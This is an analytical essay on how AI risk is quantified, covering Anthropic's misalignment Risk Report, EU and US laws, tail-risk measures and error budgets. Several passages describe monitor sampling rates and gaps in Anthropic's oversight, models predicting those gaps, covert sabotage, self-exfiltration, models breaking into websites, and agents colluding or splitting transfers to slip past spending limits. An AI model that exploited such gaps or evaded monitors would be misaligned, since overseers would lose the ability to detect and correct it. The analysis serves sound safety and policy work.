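Anthropic (2026) says on the web page introducing its policy that Risk Reports "quantify risk". The August report partly does this for misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes the report's definition of this risk as "the expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm" from misaligned behavior, which is an expected value that counts only harm from catastrophes.

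The report names eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It then divides the misalignment that could lead to them into three kinds. Some is already known, some might be unknown and affect a model's behavior in general, and some might be unknown and appear only in particular contexts. For each kind,

risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

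This resembles Srivastava's formula for the average loss per request, but Anthropic rates the factors in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and general | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in some contexts | Low (rated together with harm) | Low (rated together with probability) | Low |

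Readers can't multiply these words together without first choosing a number for each. One reader might take "very low" to mean one in 100 and "somewhat low" to mean one in three, which gives one in 300. Another might choose one in 10,000 and one in ten, which gives one in 100,000. Both could agree with every rating in the row, yet their estimates would differ by a factor of more than 300, even before they considered how bad the harm would be.

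Anthropic also gives its overall rating in words. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic did so because of recent cybersecurity incidents, while maintaining that its arguments probably still supported "very low". He notes that the terms have no strict definitions, and would be inclined to say "medium".

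The earlier rating of "very low" had already covered a range of risk levels. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for a more capable model, called it very low but higher than for previous models. Both descriptions may have been accurate, but readers can't tell from them whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

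### Can the safeguards support the rating?

The third factor in Anthropic's formula, the share of harm that safeguards don't prevent, is the easiest to examine. The August report argues that a model trying to do serious damage would usually need several attempts, and that Anthropic would probably catch at least one. If a monitor catches each attempt independently, its chance of catching at least one follows the same formula as the chance of at least one failure in n queries.

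According to Mowshowitz's summary, one monitor of Anthropic's internal use checks a 25% sample of potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents. For some other traffic in which models use tools, the sample is only 0.2%. If the monitors detected every harmful action in their samples, they would have a 94% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts by the coding agents, but only a 2% chance in the other traffic.

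The monitoring doesn't catch every attempt. A second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. If it discarded half of them, the 94% would fall to 74%. The attempts may also not be independent of the monitoring, since Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps.

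The argument also depends on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason, plan and act against their overseers without leaving evidence. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* calls this the most important claim in the analysis, because much of the rest treats the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that there is none. That inference is reasonable if the claim is true, but if models do have these capabilities, we should expect to observe no sabotage whether or not it is happening.

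Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice a serious problem in time. In one set of evaluations, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old records after similar events at OpenAI.

A safeguard can also be off when a risk estimate assumes it is on. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that for about eleven months, until April 2026, these filters weren't running on 133 million conversations with contractors. Contractors may be less likely than the public to want a weapon, so the added risk could be small. But an estimate of residual risk that assumed the filters were running would have been wrong for those conversations. The FAA's rule on hidden failures addresses the same problem by limiting how long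 a backup can be broken before somebody checks it.

The August report doesn't attempt this kind of analysis for automated research. It says that the probabilities are hard to assess and that Anthropic's staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood. This seems more honest than inventing a figure, but it complicates the last step in the policy, in which each Risk Report must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and another senior officer make the final decision, weighing a harm of unknown probability against benefits that go partly to the company.

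### "Acceptable" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in courts. Under Article 9, the provider must reduce the risks until it judges the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The Act doesn't define "acceptable". The same article requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand, which is close to a chance constraint. But the provider chooses δ, whereas Levy and Perl want the regulator to choose it.

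Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act determines acceptable risk by balancing interests in two steps. The first compares the possible harm to people's health, safety and rights with the system's purpose. For example, the Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or security purposes. The harm to privacy may be just as great in those cases, but the purpose is more important. The second step compares the reduction in risk from regulating a system with the cost to companies and public authorities. The risk that remains after both steps is the accepted risk.

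This resembles a cost-benefit test based on expected harm. But if expected harm were the only consideration, the Act could not ban a practice whose harm is severe but extremely unlikely. Gasiola and colleagues therefore read the Act as putting severity first, with legislators identifying the uses that could do grave harm and classing them as prohibited or high-risk. Probability is considered afterwards, for instance when a provider argues that its system poses no significant risk and should leave the high-risk class. On this reading, the core of a fundamental right works like a worst-case bound, because no purpose can justify intruding on it, although a very low probability may still move a system from the prohibited class to the high-risk one.

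The order of the steps gives providers an opportunity for risk hacking, which means choosing the interpretation of risk that suits them. Our systems A and B show how this could work if we assume that the Act covers financial losses and that a regulator considers probability only when a single event could cost more than $1 million.

| Event | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One query | Costs at most $10, so nobody examines its probability | Could cost $10 million, but with a probability of one in 10 billion |
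| One year | Costs about $10 million almost every year | Has a 9.5% chance of at least one $10 million error |

If the event is defined as a single query, system A passes on severity and system B's provider can argue that its probability is negligible, but neither argument works if the event is defined as a year. A provider that can choose the definition could therefore keep both systems out of the high-risk class without changing either.

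Providers can also choose how to handle uncertainty. If a test of 1,000 cases finds one failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.47%. A provider that prefers to avoid unnecessary regulation might instead report the lower bound of about 0.005%, which is about 90 times smaller.

Gasiola and colleagues find no method for calculating risk in the Commission's original impact assessment or in its guidelines up to 2025. They conclude that letting providers choose the method could lead providers to put systems in too low a risk class. This seems right, and the problem isn't limited to Europe, because a developer that writes its own capability thresholds, picks the tests and judges the results has the same freedom.

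### The Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, though they may do so in words rather than numbers. They must also define measurable risk tiers and explain why a model in a given tier is acceptable.

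Under the code, developers should define these tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, and the developer must leave a safety margin for test errors and safeguards that may fail. The developer may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own criteria.

This goes further than most voluntary frameworks because a developer has to commit to something that others can measure. But it doesn't make different companies' limits comparable. One developer could set its highest tier at the point where a model helps trained biologists, and another at the point where it helps complete beginners, and both could comply. The margin has the same weakness as Anthropic's abandoned buffer, since nobody yet knows how large it should be.

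### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines severity much more precisely. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

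The law doesn't specify how probable such an incident must be to count as "material", and it doesn't forbid a model that poses a catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, to follow that framework, and to report serious incidents. A developer could therefore comply even if its thresholds were very lax.

The severity limit also depends on what counts as one incident. A thousand separate attacks that each kill one person would cause 20 times as many deaths as the limit, but none would be a catastrophe under the law. System A's errors, at $10 each, would never qualify either. Anthropic, by contrast, uses "catastrophic" for existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, and deals with the California definition in separate documents. Its point of comparison for new weapons is COVID-19, which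 has killed more than seven million people by official counts, about 140,000 times the limit in SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also state a severity but no numerical probability. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. The Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors can check whether a company followed its own framework, but they can't determine whether the remaining risk is too high because the law sets no limit.

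"Unreasonable risk" is a familiar idea in American negligence law, and some courts have defined it by expected cost. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is at fault for omitting a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. This is an ordinary cost-benefit test, without the extra weight that ALARP gives to safety. It works best after an accident, when a court knows what went wrong and what would have prevented it. It also relies on someone being able to pay for the harm, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions.

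The next federal step is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could set a common limit for auditors to check against, or let each company set its own.

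### The documents compared

The last column gives the risk measure that each document's wording comes closest to.

| Document | Unit | Severity | Probability | Implied measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | A user, a team or a model | Global catastrophe; for new weapons, at least as bad as COVID-19 | Not "significantly more likely" | Chance constraint on added risk, followed by a comparison of risks and benefits |
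| Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, on misalignment | The models it covers, together | Catastrophe | "Low" | Expected cost, stated in words |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Sufficiently" minimized | Chance constraint with no number |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A model | "Severe" | None given | Added expected cost, applied through capability tests |
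| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | A practice | Grave harm to rights, health or safety | Usually irrelevant | Worst-case bound, with exceptions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A system and each of its hazards | Harm to health, safety or rights | "Acceptable", as the provider judges it | Severity first, then a balance of harms and benefits |
| EU Code of Practice | A model | Systemic risk | Set by the developer, if at all | Capability threshold with a safety margin |
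| California's SB 53 | A single incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | None; a severity cut-off that triggers disclosure |

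## Can the four measures be combined in one rule?

Most of the policies and laws in the last section rely on a single risk measure. Which of systems A and B is acceptable depends on the measure used. The table collects the results from earlier sections, assuming a billion queries a year and independent errors.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any error, per query | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | B |
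| Expected cost per query | 1 cent | 0.2 cents | B |
| Expected cost per year | $10 million | $2 million | B |
| Chance of an error above $1 million, per query | 0 | 1 in 10 billion | A |
| Chance of an error above $1 million, per year | 0 | 9.5% | A |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 1,000 queries | $10 | $2 | B |
| CVaR, worst 1 in 1 billion queries | $10 | $1 million | A |
| CVaR, worst 20% of years | $10.0 million | $6.0 million | B |
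| CVaR, worst 5% of years | $10.0 million | $12.0 million | A |
| Worst single loss | $10 | $10 million | A |

In an average year, B's small errors cost $9 million less than A's, and its large errors add $1 million. The expected cost includes both amounts, so it is lower for B. As a measure narrows to the worst outcomes, it gives less weight to the $9 million saving and more to the $10 million error. Counting the rows in which each system does better wouldn't show which is better overall, because anyone could add rows with other tail fractions.

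### A rule in layers

A combined rule can use each measure for the harms it suits. Several proposals first discard every option that breaks a limit, then choose the best of the rest. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) applies this to an AI system's choice of actions, and argues that an irreversible action shouldn't become acceptable just because it will probably complete the user's task. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, proposes a similar rule for people who believe in absolute moral duties. They would first rule out acts that do too badly on duty, then choose the remaining act with the highest expected value.

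With all four measures, the rule would be:

1. Physically prevent irreversible harms, or forbid the actions that could cause them.
2. Cap the yearly probability of severe harms.
3. Limit the yearly CVaR where failures may share a cause.
4. Among the systems that pass, choose the one with the greatest benefit after subtracting its expected cost.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the first and third layers. In the paper's model, detecting and reversing mistakes can't bring the tail risk of an irreversible harm within a limit, so only prevention works. This assumes that no reviewer can intercept the action in time, which isn't true of a payment that a bank holds for approval. The paper also shows that when many agents run on one AI model, adding more agents can't reduce their CVaR below a minimum set by the shared model.

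Suppose mistaken payments can't be recovered, and a regulator sets the limits below. The last column shows B with a separate check that blocks any payment above $1,000.

| Limit | A | B | B with payment check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single error can cost more than $1,000 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| At most a 1% chance per year of an error above $1 million | 0%, passes | 9.5%, fails | 0%, passes |
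| CVaR over the worst 5% of years at most $15 million, allowing for a 1% chance of a defect that multiplies errors by 100 for a week | $13.8 million, passes | $12.1 million, passes | $1.4 million, passes |
| Expected cost per year, with the same defect | $10.2 million | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |

Of the two original systems, only A passes, although its expected cost is five times B's. With the payment check, B also passes, and its expected cost is a tenth of A's. B would still be the better choice if the check delayed legitimate payments at a cost of up to about $9 million a year. Without the check, B would have to make large errors a tenth as often to meet the 1% cap, and demonstrating that would take 300 billion test queries with no large errors.

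Whether A or B meets the $15 million CVaR limit depends on how quickly the operator can fix a defect. A meets it only if the operator fixes the defect within about nine days. B with the payment check could run with the defect for more than eight months and still meet it.

### Net value within limits

The closest published version of this rule is *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), short for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency. It evaluates a whole system, including its rules for when to look something up, call a stronger model or ask a person. The score per request is

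net value = value of correct answers − λ × (cost of running, retrying and reviewing + sum of pₖ × Lₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability of failure type k, Lₖ is the damage it does, and λ converts damage into the same units as the benefits. The sum includes only damage with a defensible price, such as the loss from a mistaken refund. Other failures, such as severe clinical errors, instead have a cap on their probability, pₖ ≤ εₖ, and no amount of net value justifies exceeding it.

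Abbas and colleagues subtract costs from value because dividing value by cost would favor systems that do very little. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1. One system answers 20% of requests correctly at 1 cent per request, and another answers 90% correctly at 10 cents per request. The first has the higher ratio of value to cost, 20 compared with 9, but its net value is 19 cents per request, compared with 80 cents for the second.

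They also want the caps to hold for every affected group. A medical chatbot could meet a cap of one severe error in 10,000 on average while failing one in 200 patients in a group that sends 1% of the queries. But checking this would require about 30,000 error-free test cases for each group.

*RADE* is a conceptual proposal with no experiments. Its caps apply to each request, so the yearly chance of a severe failure can still grow with traffic. It also sets no limit on CVaR.

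The operator benefits from loose caps and low estimates of damage, so Abbas and colleagues argue that it shouldn't set them alone. Levy and Perl want public deliberation to set the permitted failure rates, and say that no major jurisdiction has yet done this.

### Is 0.1% a justified limit?

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, proposes specific numbers. A failure budget is the number of failures a service may have per 1,000 requests, with severe failures counting for more:

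| Use | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Critical decisions, such as credit or medical triage | 1 |
| Customer service | 5 |
| Internal tools | 20 |
| Experiments | 100 |

A critical failure counts as three, a high-severity one as two, a medium one as one and a low one as half.

The strictest budget, 0.1%, has little support. Bajaj calls it consistent with the Basel requirements on model risk and with a British consumer-protection standard, but quotes no figure from either. Bajaj's reference for the Basel requirements is actually an EU regulation on digital resilience.

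The limit also seems too loose. A credit service with 100,000 requests a month could have 33 critical failures in that time without exceeding it. In Bajaj's example, a service of that size has one critical and one high-severity failure in a month. These two failures use 5% of the budget under the paper's formula, but the paper reports 50% and issues a warning.

The weights do little to account for rare disasters. If A's $10 errors are low severity and B's $10 million errors are critical, one of B's errors counts as much as six of A's. A would use 50% of the strictest budget and B only 5%.

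Bajaj's advice on procedure is more useful. Legal, compliance, product and engineering staff should agree on a budget for each use before anyone selects a model. They also need a way to detect failures, since unnoticed failures can't be counted against the budget. In 19 of the 36 public incidents Bajaj studied, no alert went off.

### Spending a budget over time

Site reliability engineers, who keep software companies' large online services running, already manage ordinary failures with error budgets. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service that aims to answer 99.999% of queries successfully each quarter. The other 0.001% is its error budget, and a fault that affects 0.0002% of the quarter's queries uses a fifth of it. Developers may release new versions until the budget runs out, and then they pause releases and work on reliability.

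Pausing releases helps because changes cause roughly 70% of outages, according to *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018). The policy still allows urgent and security fixes, and it requires an investigation if one incident uses more than 20% of a four-week error budget. Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze on new features as a last resort.

If B's target were 99.9%, it could make about 250,000 errors a quarter, and it would normally make a tenth of that many. A faulty release that got 1% of answers wrong would use up the quarter's error budget in about nine days, so operators could notice the problem and respond while the losses were still modest.

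This doesn't work for B's large errors. A 1% yearly cap allows about 0.01 of them a year, so the first one would use up a century's allowance, and until then the operator's records would show no large errors. An operator can only divide such a cap in advance. Banerjee and Raju show how to split it equally among data, hardware and models, and over time, though they note that equal shares are simple but may be inefficient. With monthly periods, each component would get about 0.03% a month.

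Google also treats an availability target as a maximum, because exceeding it by much wastes opportunities to add features. This makes sense for pages that fail to load, but a company shouldn't treat permitted deaths as an allowance to use up. Google says two faults that cause the same number of errors can do very different harm. Missing profile pictures call for a prompt repair, while showing users' private contacts to strangers can justify shutting down the service.

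A new model version should start with only what remains of the previous version's yearly budget. If each release came with a fresh budget, a company that released a model every month would get twelve budgets a year. Test evidence shouldn't carry over as easily. In Srivastava's method, each test result lists the components it depends on. By default, a major change to a critical component invalidates the result, a minor change requires a new test, and a patch requires only a review. Many patches could still add up to a different system, so Srivastava advises operators to limit the total change.

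### Splitting deployments and redefining failures

If B handled a tenth of the traffic, its yearly chance of a $10 million error would be just under 1%, and it would meet the cap. But ten subsidiaries could each run B at that volume, and the chance that at least one made such an error in a year would still be 9.5%. To prevent this, a regulator would have to apply the cap to all users of the same model combined. Srivastava's rules also help, because they don't count reducing a system's share of traffic as controlling a severe harm. They require a safeguard that stops the harm from reaching people.

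Separate limits can fail within a single company too. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulate 50 purchasing agents that may each spend up to $50,000 per order, in a company that tolerates $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure a day. When a price alert prompts them all to buy, every order is within its own limit, but total exposure averages 2.4 times what the company tolerates, or 48 times with 1,000 agents.

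Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's remedy is a shared budget. Before each purchase, the system sets aside a cautious estimate of the loss and refuses the order if the total would exceed $250,000. The company stayed within its limit in all 300 simulated runs. An attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders got all of it past the individual limits. With the shared budget, only $459,000 got through, however small the orders were.

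The shared budget allowed only 14% of purchases during the rush. It also depends on accurate labels and prices. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, the company exceeded its limit in 77% of runs. It did so in 59% of runs when the event that triggered the purchases also reduced how much money the company could recover. An attacker could also exploit the budget's regular resets, and got 72% of transfers through by spreading them over three budget periods.

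Operators can also change what counts as a failure, which is a form of risk hacking. Suppose the regulator uses only the 1% cap and the CVaR limit, and B splits each mistaken $10 million payment into twelve, none above $1 million. The cap no longer applies. B's yearly losses are unchanged, so its CVaR is still within the limit. The regulator should therefore count all losses from one cause as a single event, and somebody other than the operator should classify them. Thurgood's policy requires a team to work on reliability if it met its target only because errors were put in the wrong category.

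Philosophers have found similar problems with moral rules that give some duties absolute priority. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that such rules risk being irrelevant, being absurdly demanding, or permitting each of two acts but not both together. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives an example of an absurd demand. If "do not kill" applied to any risk of death, an AI could never drive a car. A probability threshold would let it drive, but would also permit each of B's ten subsidiaries while forbidding the group.

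Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people, so the combined probability across separate people isn't relevant. This is a good defense of limits on each person's risk, which stays the same if an operator divides its customers among subsidiaries. It doesn't help defend a cap on disasters for society as a whole, because such a cap is meant to limit the combined probability.

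### When a cap costs lives

A cap can also forbid a system that would do far more good than harm. Suppose an AI for dispatching ambulances would save 100 lives a year but has a 2% yearly chance of an outage that kills 50 people. Outages would kill an average of one person a year, yet a 1% cap would forbid the system. Weighing deaths would justify this only if each death in an outage counted as at least 100 times as bad as a death the system could prevent.

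A defender of the cap can reply that the estimate of 100 lives may come from the company selling the system. The operator may also meet the cap by keeping human dispatchers ready to take over. Another option is to compare the system with the one it replaces, which may have outages too. If none of this resolves the conflict, an exception seems better than a looser cap for everyone. Srivastava would require any exception to have a stated reason, a named approver and an expiry date.

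### Could a cap discourage testing?

A cap can conflict with expected-utility theory by making information seem harmful. Suppose a system provides $5 million in benefits a year and has a 0.9% yearly chance of causing a disaster. A free test would show whether the chance is really 0.3% or 1.5%, which are equally likely. If the cap on that chance is 1%, an operator who skips the test may deploy the system and gain $5 million. An operator who runs the test has a 50% chance of having to withdraw the system, so the expected benefit falls to $2.5 million. In expected-utility theory, free information can't make a decision maker worse off on average, because they can always ignore it.

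In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974), R. A. Blau described a case in which information had a negative value under a chance constraint. Nau later used another numerical example, in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, to show how hard it is to explain the value of information in such problems.

The conflict disappears in this example if the disaster would cost over $333 million. The test reduces the overall chance of disaster from 0.9% to 0.15%, because the operator deploys only the safer version. At that cost, the reduction is worth more than the lost $2.5 million, and an expected-cost calculation would also reject the system at 1.5%. But an operator that wouldn't pay for the disaster still has a reason to avoid the test, so the regulator should decide which tests are compulsory.
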